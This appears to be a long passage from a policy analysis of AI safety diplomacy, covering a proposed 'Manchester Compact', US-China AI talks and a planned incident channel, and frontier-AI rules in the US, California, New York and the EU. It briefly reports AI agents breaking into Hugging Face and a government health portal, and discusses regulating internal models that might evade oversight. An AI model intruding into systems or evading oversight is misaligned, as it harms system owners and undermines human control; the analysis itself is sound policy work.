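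American voters and investors, as well as Beijing, listen to what a US president says about AI. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, so a promise of caution could lose the president support at home. Refusing to sign a declaration can win support, and it assures companies that the government will not slow them down. In 2023 the members of the G7, a group of large democracies, drew up a code of conduct with instructions for developers to test their models for biological threats. By 2025, expressing concern about AI carried no greater risk abroad, but it had become less welcome in Washington. The same domestic pressures may explain why the G7's statement on AI that year did not use the word "safety" once.

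Britain's motive is harder to identify. If the government really thought the statement too weak, we would expect it to have sought something stronger elsewhere. It did keep funding its institute, whose new name stressed security, but it also kept delaying its own AI legislation, and Chatham House says it concentrated on attracting US investment. Britain may have refused mainly to stay close to Washington, but the evidence is consistent with either explanation.

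The difference matters because a careful government that refuses to sign on principle can make other careful governments' signatures less convincing. The state in the earlier example goes slow only if it puts the chance that its rival is careful above 45%, and it starts at 40%. If every careful government signs a declaration but a third of the reckless ones refuse, a signature raises the estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 50%, which is enough. If a quarter of careful governments also refuse, because they find the text too weak, a signature raises the estimate only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%, and the state goes fast.

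In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, talk works only if some players admit to being hawks. The American refusal to sign in Paris was such an admission, and rivals had good reason to believe it. But it concerned international rules more than safety, and the US institute went on testing models. A year later the United States signed in New Delhi, even though Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led its delegation, said that it totally rejected global governance of AI. Its signature therefore revealed much less about its policy than its refusal had.

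China's signature in Paris is similarly weak evidence of caution. The statement included no commitment that would have slowed Chinese companies, and China did not sign the Seoul text that might have led to such a commitment.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement on AI safety for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. He had told the UN in September that he wanted common principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the agreement the "Manchester Compact" and lists four "guardrails":

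1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from AISI, parts of which he read to a committee of MPs. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

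This makes the first guardrail much more demanding than it looks. If nobody knows how to keep the next generation of systems under control, a government can guarantee control only by being ready to hold those systems back. The guardrails do not mention doing so, and without a rule for when development has to wait, the first one only describes a good outcome, as the Bletchley text did.

The second and third are easier to turn into obligations. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggests that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, apparently a reference to METR's assessment. An effective compact would have to specify which models the experts can see, including those a company uses only internally,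 and who decides what the experts may publish or pass on to governments.

Britain could do more alone. It intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order has some justification, since most frontier companies are based elsewhere and could move work out of Britain. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A law giving AISI the right to test models there would have real drawbacks for Britain, but it would also show other governments that Britain accepted the rules it was asking them to adopt.

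The government has taken some smaller steps. Burnham has set up a cabinet committee on AI and offered AISI's help to other countries. The latest budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the government has not said how much is for testing. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which is the first deadline for judging the proposal. The standards would be a natural place to set the thresholds that were expected at the Paris summit but not delivered.

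The G20 cannot compel the United States or China to cooperate, and the United States is the main obstacle. In September it asked the other G20 members not to create any new institutions for governing AI, and President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that his administration wants other countries to follow its lead on AI but is divided at home. The division may leave some room for persuasion. China's difficulty is with the third guardrail. Chatham House argues that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

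Burnham's supporters may try to work around this. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico investigation, quotes an unnamed senior figure who favours something close to a "coalition of the willing". It adds that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. A coalition without the United States or China would control little of the research, but its members could still agree not to buy or license models whose developers refuse independent checks. They might lose access to the best systems as a result. Chatham House finds that many of these countries care more about access to AI than about governing it strictly, which makes them unlikely to take that risk unless an accident or attack changes their minds.

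Another weakness is that the G20 leaders will not meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If software improvements keep doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, it will have risen about sixfold between the proposal and the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. Interim deadlines would help, such as one in the spring for agreeing on thresholds and one in the summer for the first joint tests.

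Having each country's institute check its own companies against common standards might avoid both the American and the Chinese objections, because the G20 would not need a new body and no foreigner would handle the weights. But rival countries would have to trust each institute to be honest about its own country's companies. They would also have to believe that it had the staff and legal powers to find problems, which is doubtful for an American institute with a budget of $10 million and no general right to see what the companies are building.

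## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have also held direct talks on AI. Most of the leading AI companies are in these two countries, so each can offer to hold back if the other does, which few countries at a summit can do. Their officials held a first round of talks in 2024, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. By late November the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but neither had agreed to slow AI development. Trump had also announced "joint guardrails" without specifying them.

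### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but each criticized the other in its own account. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Beijing had come to talk about access to chips. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

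Biden and Xi were more specific when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' accounts, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Neither side gave up much by making the nuclear statement. The United States had made human control its policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China meant to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because it depends on software and procedures in the most secret part of each country's armed forces. Still, the statement is easier to believe than most promises that are easy to make and hard to check. It is self-committing, because few leaders would want to give up such a decision. It also comes close to being self-signalling, unlike a general promise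 to be careful, because a state that did automate its retaliation would have a reason to say so. An automatic response deters only an enemy who knows about it. But keeping the promise would not slow the development of AI.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) reported that the White House presented the first results as a businesslike reset of trade, while Beijing presented them as the start of several years of "strategic stability". The American fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), adopted the Chinese phrase. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing wanted a calmer relationship to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

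Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Chinese academics were more hopeful in a commentary from Fudan University (2026), which credits the meeting with moving dialogue on AI into a more pragmatic framework and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in a Stanford University forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

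China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI again shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. On 24 September, the day of the main meeting, Trump ruled out new guardrails. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the meeting to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump's claim about China could still be consistent with this if Xi wanted safeguards in general but none that would limit Chinese companies.

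The two governments published their results at the end of the visit. The American text is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it contains three undertakings on AI:

- The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits.
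- The next exchange would take place by November 2026.
- They would set up a communication channel for incidents.

China's foreign ministry announced an eight-point consensus that included the same dialogue, month and channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These are the most definite results of the three meetings, because both sides described them in much the same way and one had a deadline.

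The accounts differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". China's official account of the November meeting still refers to artificial intelligence. The name hardly matters, but the episode suggests that the White House may describe a polite response as an agreement, which is a reason for caution about later agreements that only American officials have reported.

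### How the incident channel might work

The two governments have good reason to want a channel of communication. In 2026 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and would have to decide whether anyone had ordered it.

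A warning helps show that an intrusion was an accident only if a government that had ordered the attack would be less likely to send it than one that had not. Once the victim has discovered the intrusion, both an honest government and a dishonest one would call it an accident. An earlier warning is more informative because it lets the victim shut the agents out, which a deliberate attacker would not want.

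Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing at first thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It believes Washington would warn it in time about 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. A warning then lowers the chance that the intrusion was an attack to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. If Beijing finds the intrusion without a warning, the chance rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

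A channel therefore makes silence look suspicious, which is dangerous if Washington is silent because the company has told it nothing. If American officials heard about only 10% of accidents in time, silence should leave Beijing's estimate at about 51%, but Beijing would still put it at 70% if it overestimated how much they knew.

The channel depends on what each government can learn from its own companies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

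Neither government has published such a threshold, and the experts VOA interviewed differed on what it might be. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts, some about trivial intrusions, but could give warning before the damage was done. Chan's would be easier to agree on, but by the time a hospital had shut down, the government of the affected country would probably already know about the attack.

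Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said news of an incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. A system of voluntary warnings is poorly suited to deliberate attacks, since the attacker is the party least likely to send one. The channel could still help if the attacker were a criminal group or a third country, or if one government wanted to ask the other whether it was responsible.

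Staffing is unsettled too. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the proposal with Chinese officials before the September summit, says each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz (2026) had written in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of notification each side would give.

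The two governments may find it hardest to agree on what each must do after an alert. To be useful, a warning would have to describe what the AI system was doing and how to stop it, and the receiving government would want to know whether the sender had shut it down. Those details could reveal what a company's newest model can do and where its security is weak. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. A government would probably send very few warnings if it expected its rival to exploit every one.

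The channel would also need someone to answer it in a crisis. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Even a channel that worked perfectly would do little to prevent accidents, because its main purpose is to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Two states would want that in a prisoner's dilemma as much as in a stag hunt, so agreeing to a channel is little evidence that either intends to be careful. A channel could even strengthen the case for racing by making accidents less harmful. In the worked example, a fall in L from 180 to 160 would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This effect would matter only to a government close to the boundary between the two games, and the lower risk of war probably outweighs it.

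### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

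Sharing testing methods could do more for safety than the incident channel. If one country has found a better way to detect a dangerous ability, the other could use it to prevent an accident without slowing its AI development. But a test can also show how to build the ability it is meant to detect. The governments would probably have to start with general methods, which are less useful but safer to share.

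Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that both wanted relations to stay stable but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The Chinese government published its account the same day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had not yet published one. The American version therefore comes from remarks that Trump and Bessent made on 20 November. The Chinese version in the table comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

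| Subject | American officials | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| General safeguards | The leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more on safety risks |
| Human control | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning military use |
| Status | An agreement between both leaders | Xi's own view of what should happen |

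Trump's announcement was a clear change from September. "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", he told reporters, after joking that the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would cover, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in either country.

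A change of policy after an accident is one sign that a government had underestimated the danger. The same KJZZ report notes that Trump was facing growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He also had a political motive, because voters from both parties had shown at that month's midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. The announcement had no content, so it cannot show whether the outages or the politics mattered more.

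Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI was among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

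The narrower promise would change little, because people already make governments' decisions about wars and large offensives. Involving a human in every military decision would be much more demanding, since it would cover the choice of individual targets by drones and missile defences that may have only seconds to react. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a hundred suggested targets an hour is involved in each decision but has little control over it.

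The 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but less certain. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, which applied to a single decision. Only an American official has described the 2026 military agreement, and his wording varied within one interview. Both countries had also declined to sign the principles on military AI that other governments agreed to in A Coruña in February. They may have disliked those principles for other reasons, but their refusal makes it harder to assume that they now mean the demanding version.

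It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Korea Times suggested in September that the phrase might refer to the leaders' own meeting, in which case they met the deadline when Xi raised AI in Shenzhen. Bessent's speech had led people to expect something more substantial, with the two sides comparing how they test models. There is no mention of such a session in Xinhua's account or in reports of Bessent's remarks after the summit. This silence is mild evidence that it did not happen, since both governments wanted to present the summit as a success and had every reason to announce one. But technical officials may have met privately, or the governments may have postponed the session by a few weeks.

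### What each side did to get ahead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips can use them remotely by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, and the new rule restricts this. It could slow Chinese developers considerably, because training a leading model takes many advanced chips, wherever they are.

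China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. China had strong leverage. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. It could also bring back controls on rare earths, though that would end the trade truce.

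Xi responded with hospitality instead, at least in public. He broke with decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, and told him they should manage disagreements constructively. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option. If she is right, Xi had a reason to speak warmly about cooperation on AI whatever he thought of AI's dangers.

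The United States still allows some chip sales to China. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry. If so, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later, so that it can compete for longer. But Bessent has an interest in describing the controls as a success, and Chinese companies may also have ordered few chips because they doubted that the licences would last.

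American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times. After Shenzhen he promised to keep building data centres at home and to stop American companies from building them abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He added that the military understanding was unrelated to this competition.

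China has been less blunt. In his reported remarks in Washington and Shenzhen, Xi neither refused to slow down nor offered to limit Chinese development. The closest thing to a Chinese refusal is Trump's second-hand statement that China also wanted to leave AI where it was.

In September the United States had agreed only to talk and to set up a channel, so the chip rule did not break any promise made then. The argument that a longer lead gives time for safety work would be more convincing if the administration had said how it would use that time. When the United States restricts China's access to chips while offering to discuss safety, it looks to Beijing much as if the United States wants China to be careful so that the United States can win.

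The rule may also change what China would accept. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind agrees to pause only if it fears a loss of control more than the leader does. Export controls could therefore make a joint pause less attractive to China by widening the American lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a state with very little chance of winning tends to hold back, which suggests the opposite effect. Which effect applies depends on whether Beijing still thinks it can catch up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official on the US National Security Council, believes it does.

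### Talk instead of action, or a first step?

The talks can be seen as a substitute for action because in six months they had led mostly to more talks. The leaders discussed guardrails in May, Trump rejected guardrails in September, and he announced them in November without any content. Meanwhile the United States wrote a detailed rule on remote access to chips, so it could also have named an office to receive Chinese warnings. Even if the talks never lead to anything, Trump can use them to tell worried voters that he is dealing with the danger, and Xi can use them to calm the dispute over chips.

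Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said in the Bloomberg report on the summit that diplomacy between the leaders would not change the basic American choice to compete strategically with China. On the American side, McGuire similarly thinks that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

But McGuire also thinks that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence between them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but said that later agreements could build on a modest one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Such a conversation would be useful if it led the less worried government to take the danger more seriously.

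The encouraging precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Little of the credit for the treaty belongs to the hotline, because the two governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s and the crisis had frightened both of them. The arms race also continued. The superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for years after that. Rivals can begin with communication and reach real limits later, but in this case the limits took separate negotiations and many years.

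He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wants the United States to take concrete steps to undo the harm he thinks its recent measures have done. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the presidents had already agreed on a range of issues and that officials should now carry out those agreements. Neither was speaking mainly about AI, but Wu's point applies to it because the presidents have agreed on a channel and the next steps are administrative.

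The evidence so far does not show that the September promise was empty. The two governments set no deadline for opening the channel, and two months is a short time for rivals to agree on thresholds and procedures. The announcement about guardrails is weaker because it commits neither government to anything specific.

American statements also fit poorly with the idea that states promise caution to make their rivals careful. Trump and Bessent say openly that the United States will try to stay ahead, so Beijing has no reason to relax. Their reassurances seem meant more for Americans, or for preventing an accidental conflict. Xi's calls for human control fit the idea better. China is behind, would benefit if the United States slowed down, and gives up nothing by asking for safeguards. But a Chinese leader who sincerely feared the technology would make the same request, and it is impossible to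 tell which motive Xi has without some sign of what China would accept in return.

### What the next meetings would have to produce

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They have also promised an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which would be a natural place for details on AI. A real first step should produce most of the following within a few months:

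- **Contacts.** Each government names the office that will send and receive alerts, with technical staff who can respond at any hour.
- **A threshold.** Both publish, or at least agree in writing, which incidents require a warning, with examples.
- **Duties after an alert.** The agreement sets a time limit and a minimum of information, and settles whether the sender must shut the system down.
- **Reporting at home.** Each government can show that its companies have to report such incidents quickly enough for it to pass them on.
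- **A rehearsal.** Officials send a practice alert and check that the right people receive it.
- **A dated session of the dialogue.** Officials exchange test methods or accounts of recent incidents, and both governments confirm that they met.

A government that intended to race could do all of this, since none of it would slow its companies much. Doing so would show that both sides were serious about avoiding an accidental conflict. The guardrails would show that either side was prepared to be careful only if they included something a reckless government would not accept, such as a limit on its own most advanced systems that the other could check. Both countries' accounts would also have to include the text, so that neither could later claim to have agreed to something else.

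A state that distrusts its rival may compete and negotiate at the same time, so continued American export controls would not by themselves prove that the talks were insincere. A better test is whether the channel survives a dispute over something else. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the new Congress may press for tighter chip controls. If either government suspends the AI channel over such a dispute, that will show it values the channel mainly as leverage. The case for a first step will be much stronger if the two countries go on exchanging warnings while they argue about tariffs and chips.

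## What Washington, Beijing and Brussels require of their own AI companies

A government can regulate its own companies without a rival's agreement, so its domestic rules are a good test of whether it means what it says about risk. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord and some state laws, China had detailed rules for AI services, and the European Union had the broadest law of the three. All three approaches are weakest on companies' internal use of AI to build more AI.

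### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company undertakes to:

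1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and receiving the teams' and auditors' reports.

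The Accord is voluntary, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can apparently pick its own auditor and decide how much to show, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest how much that could matter. The auditors report to the board, not to the government. None of the four steps requires a company to stop training or withhold a model while it fixes a problem.

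The original text had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders should be able to tell by February whether each company has an auditor and a working committee, but a company could meet every deadline without publishing the auditor's findings or delaying a model.

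The first step adds little, because the companies were already testing their own models. The auditor and the board committee may require bigger changes at some of them. But the main consequence of breaking the promise would be some embarrassment for the company and the White House.

The administration also had political reasons to want an agreement. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites the poll and reports that Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution". At the same event he repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

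### What the federal government has done itself

Trump had already signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that was meant to let officials review powerful models before their public release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A draft from May gave the government 90 days, but the final order gave it 30 after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Because the review is tied to public release, a company that kept its best model for its own research would apparently not trigger it.

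In August the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House annoyed smaller companies by not publishing the resulting rules. There may be good security reasons to keep the rules secret, but doing so means they cannot reassure a rival government.

In October 2026 Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Its report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk that will cover cyber security, biosecurity, and "model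 control and accountability".

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. This is the most promising item on the list because such a duty would give Washington the information it needs to warn Beijing about a runaway agent through the planned incident channel. But the task force must also consider the harm excessive regulation could do, and officials expect it to leave risk management mainly to the industry.

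Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no authorisation from Congress and no durable strategy. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity, and it is too early to tell. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord, but by December task force members were setting dates with the companies.

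Trump's statements have varied from week to week. Ingham's *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026) reports that in mid-September he rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. By 14 September he was presenting himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). On the day of the Accord he promised that the government would never "stifle" AI. In November, after the Democrats won the midterms, he told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with the Democrats on safeguards. But he opposed any rule that would leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. On 19 November, the day before he announced joint guardrails with Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed any "globalist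 regulation" of AI but urged care with its "bad elements", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

Most of these remarks fit the position that safeguards are acceptable as long as they do not threaten the American lead. How many safeguards this allows depends on how strictly Trump applies it. In the worked example, being careful always lowers a state's chance of winning, so a president who refused to give up any of that chance would never be careful.

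### California and New York

In the United States, the most extensive mandatory rules for frontier AI companies come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. States also regulate particular uses of AI. Illinois, for example, banned AI systems from providing therapy in 2025, but such laws barely affect how companies build their models.

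In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how far laws like these cover internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. They argue that internal use can be riskier than public release. Companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Outsiders are less likely to notice problems, because customers and independent researchers do not have access to the system.

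The two state laws are partial exceptions to Chan and colleagues' warning that reporting laws largely leave out internal use. Each requires a large frontier developer to:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight
- review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally"
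- send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every quarter
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These duties bear directly on automated AI research, but neither law defines "extensively". A company could have AI write most of its code and still claim the use was experimental. The state receives a summary without the underlying test results and cannot check it independently. Of the two laws, only New York's requires developers to register, which at least tells officials whom to ask, and only California's protects employees who report dangers.

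The laws are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose and may judge each one too small.

Automated research would make this worse. Training efficiency now improves by nearly 60% each quarter. At the end of the 17-month acceleration calculated earlier, a quarterly summary would have to cover more than two years of progress at today's speed.

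Penalties are small too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that expected to gain billions from a few months' lead would hardly notice these fines, although it might care about the publicity or what a court case would reveal.

Even these laws have faced federal opposition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it. Supporters had warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

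A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main penalty applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore run a powerful system internally for years and break the law without anyone finding out. Officials would have to know about the system before they could ask for its code, data or weights.

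### The European Union

The EU's AI Act provides the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to test them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, ordering companies to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

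It is less certain whether the Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it does, because a company can put a system into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model should not qualify. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and those that sign are also expected to manage risks throughout a model's life.

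The Commission would still learn little about a model that a company never releases. The code requires a detailed report, with test results, only when a company places a model on the market. Before that, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. They can ask for more, but they need some reason. Most frontier companies also do much of their research in the United States, and a model that helps researchers in San Francisco but never reaches a European customer would probably fall outside the Act.

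While these powers were coming into force, the EU postponed another part of the law. Companies that sell or use "high-risk" systems, for instance to screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were to face strict duties from August 2026. They now have until December 2027, and makers of products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and that simpler rules would make European business more competitive. Abiri cites its April 2025 plan to make the EU "a global leader" in AI, which had already stressed competitiveness.

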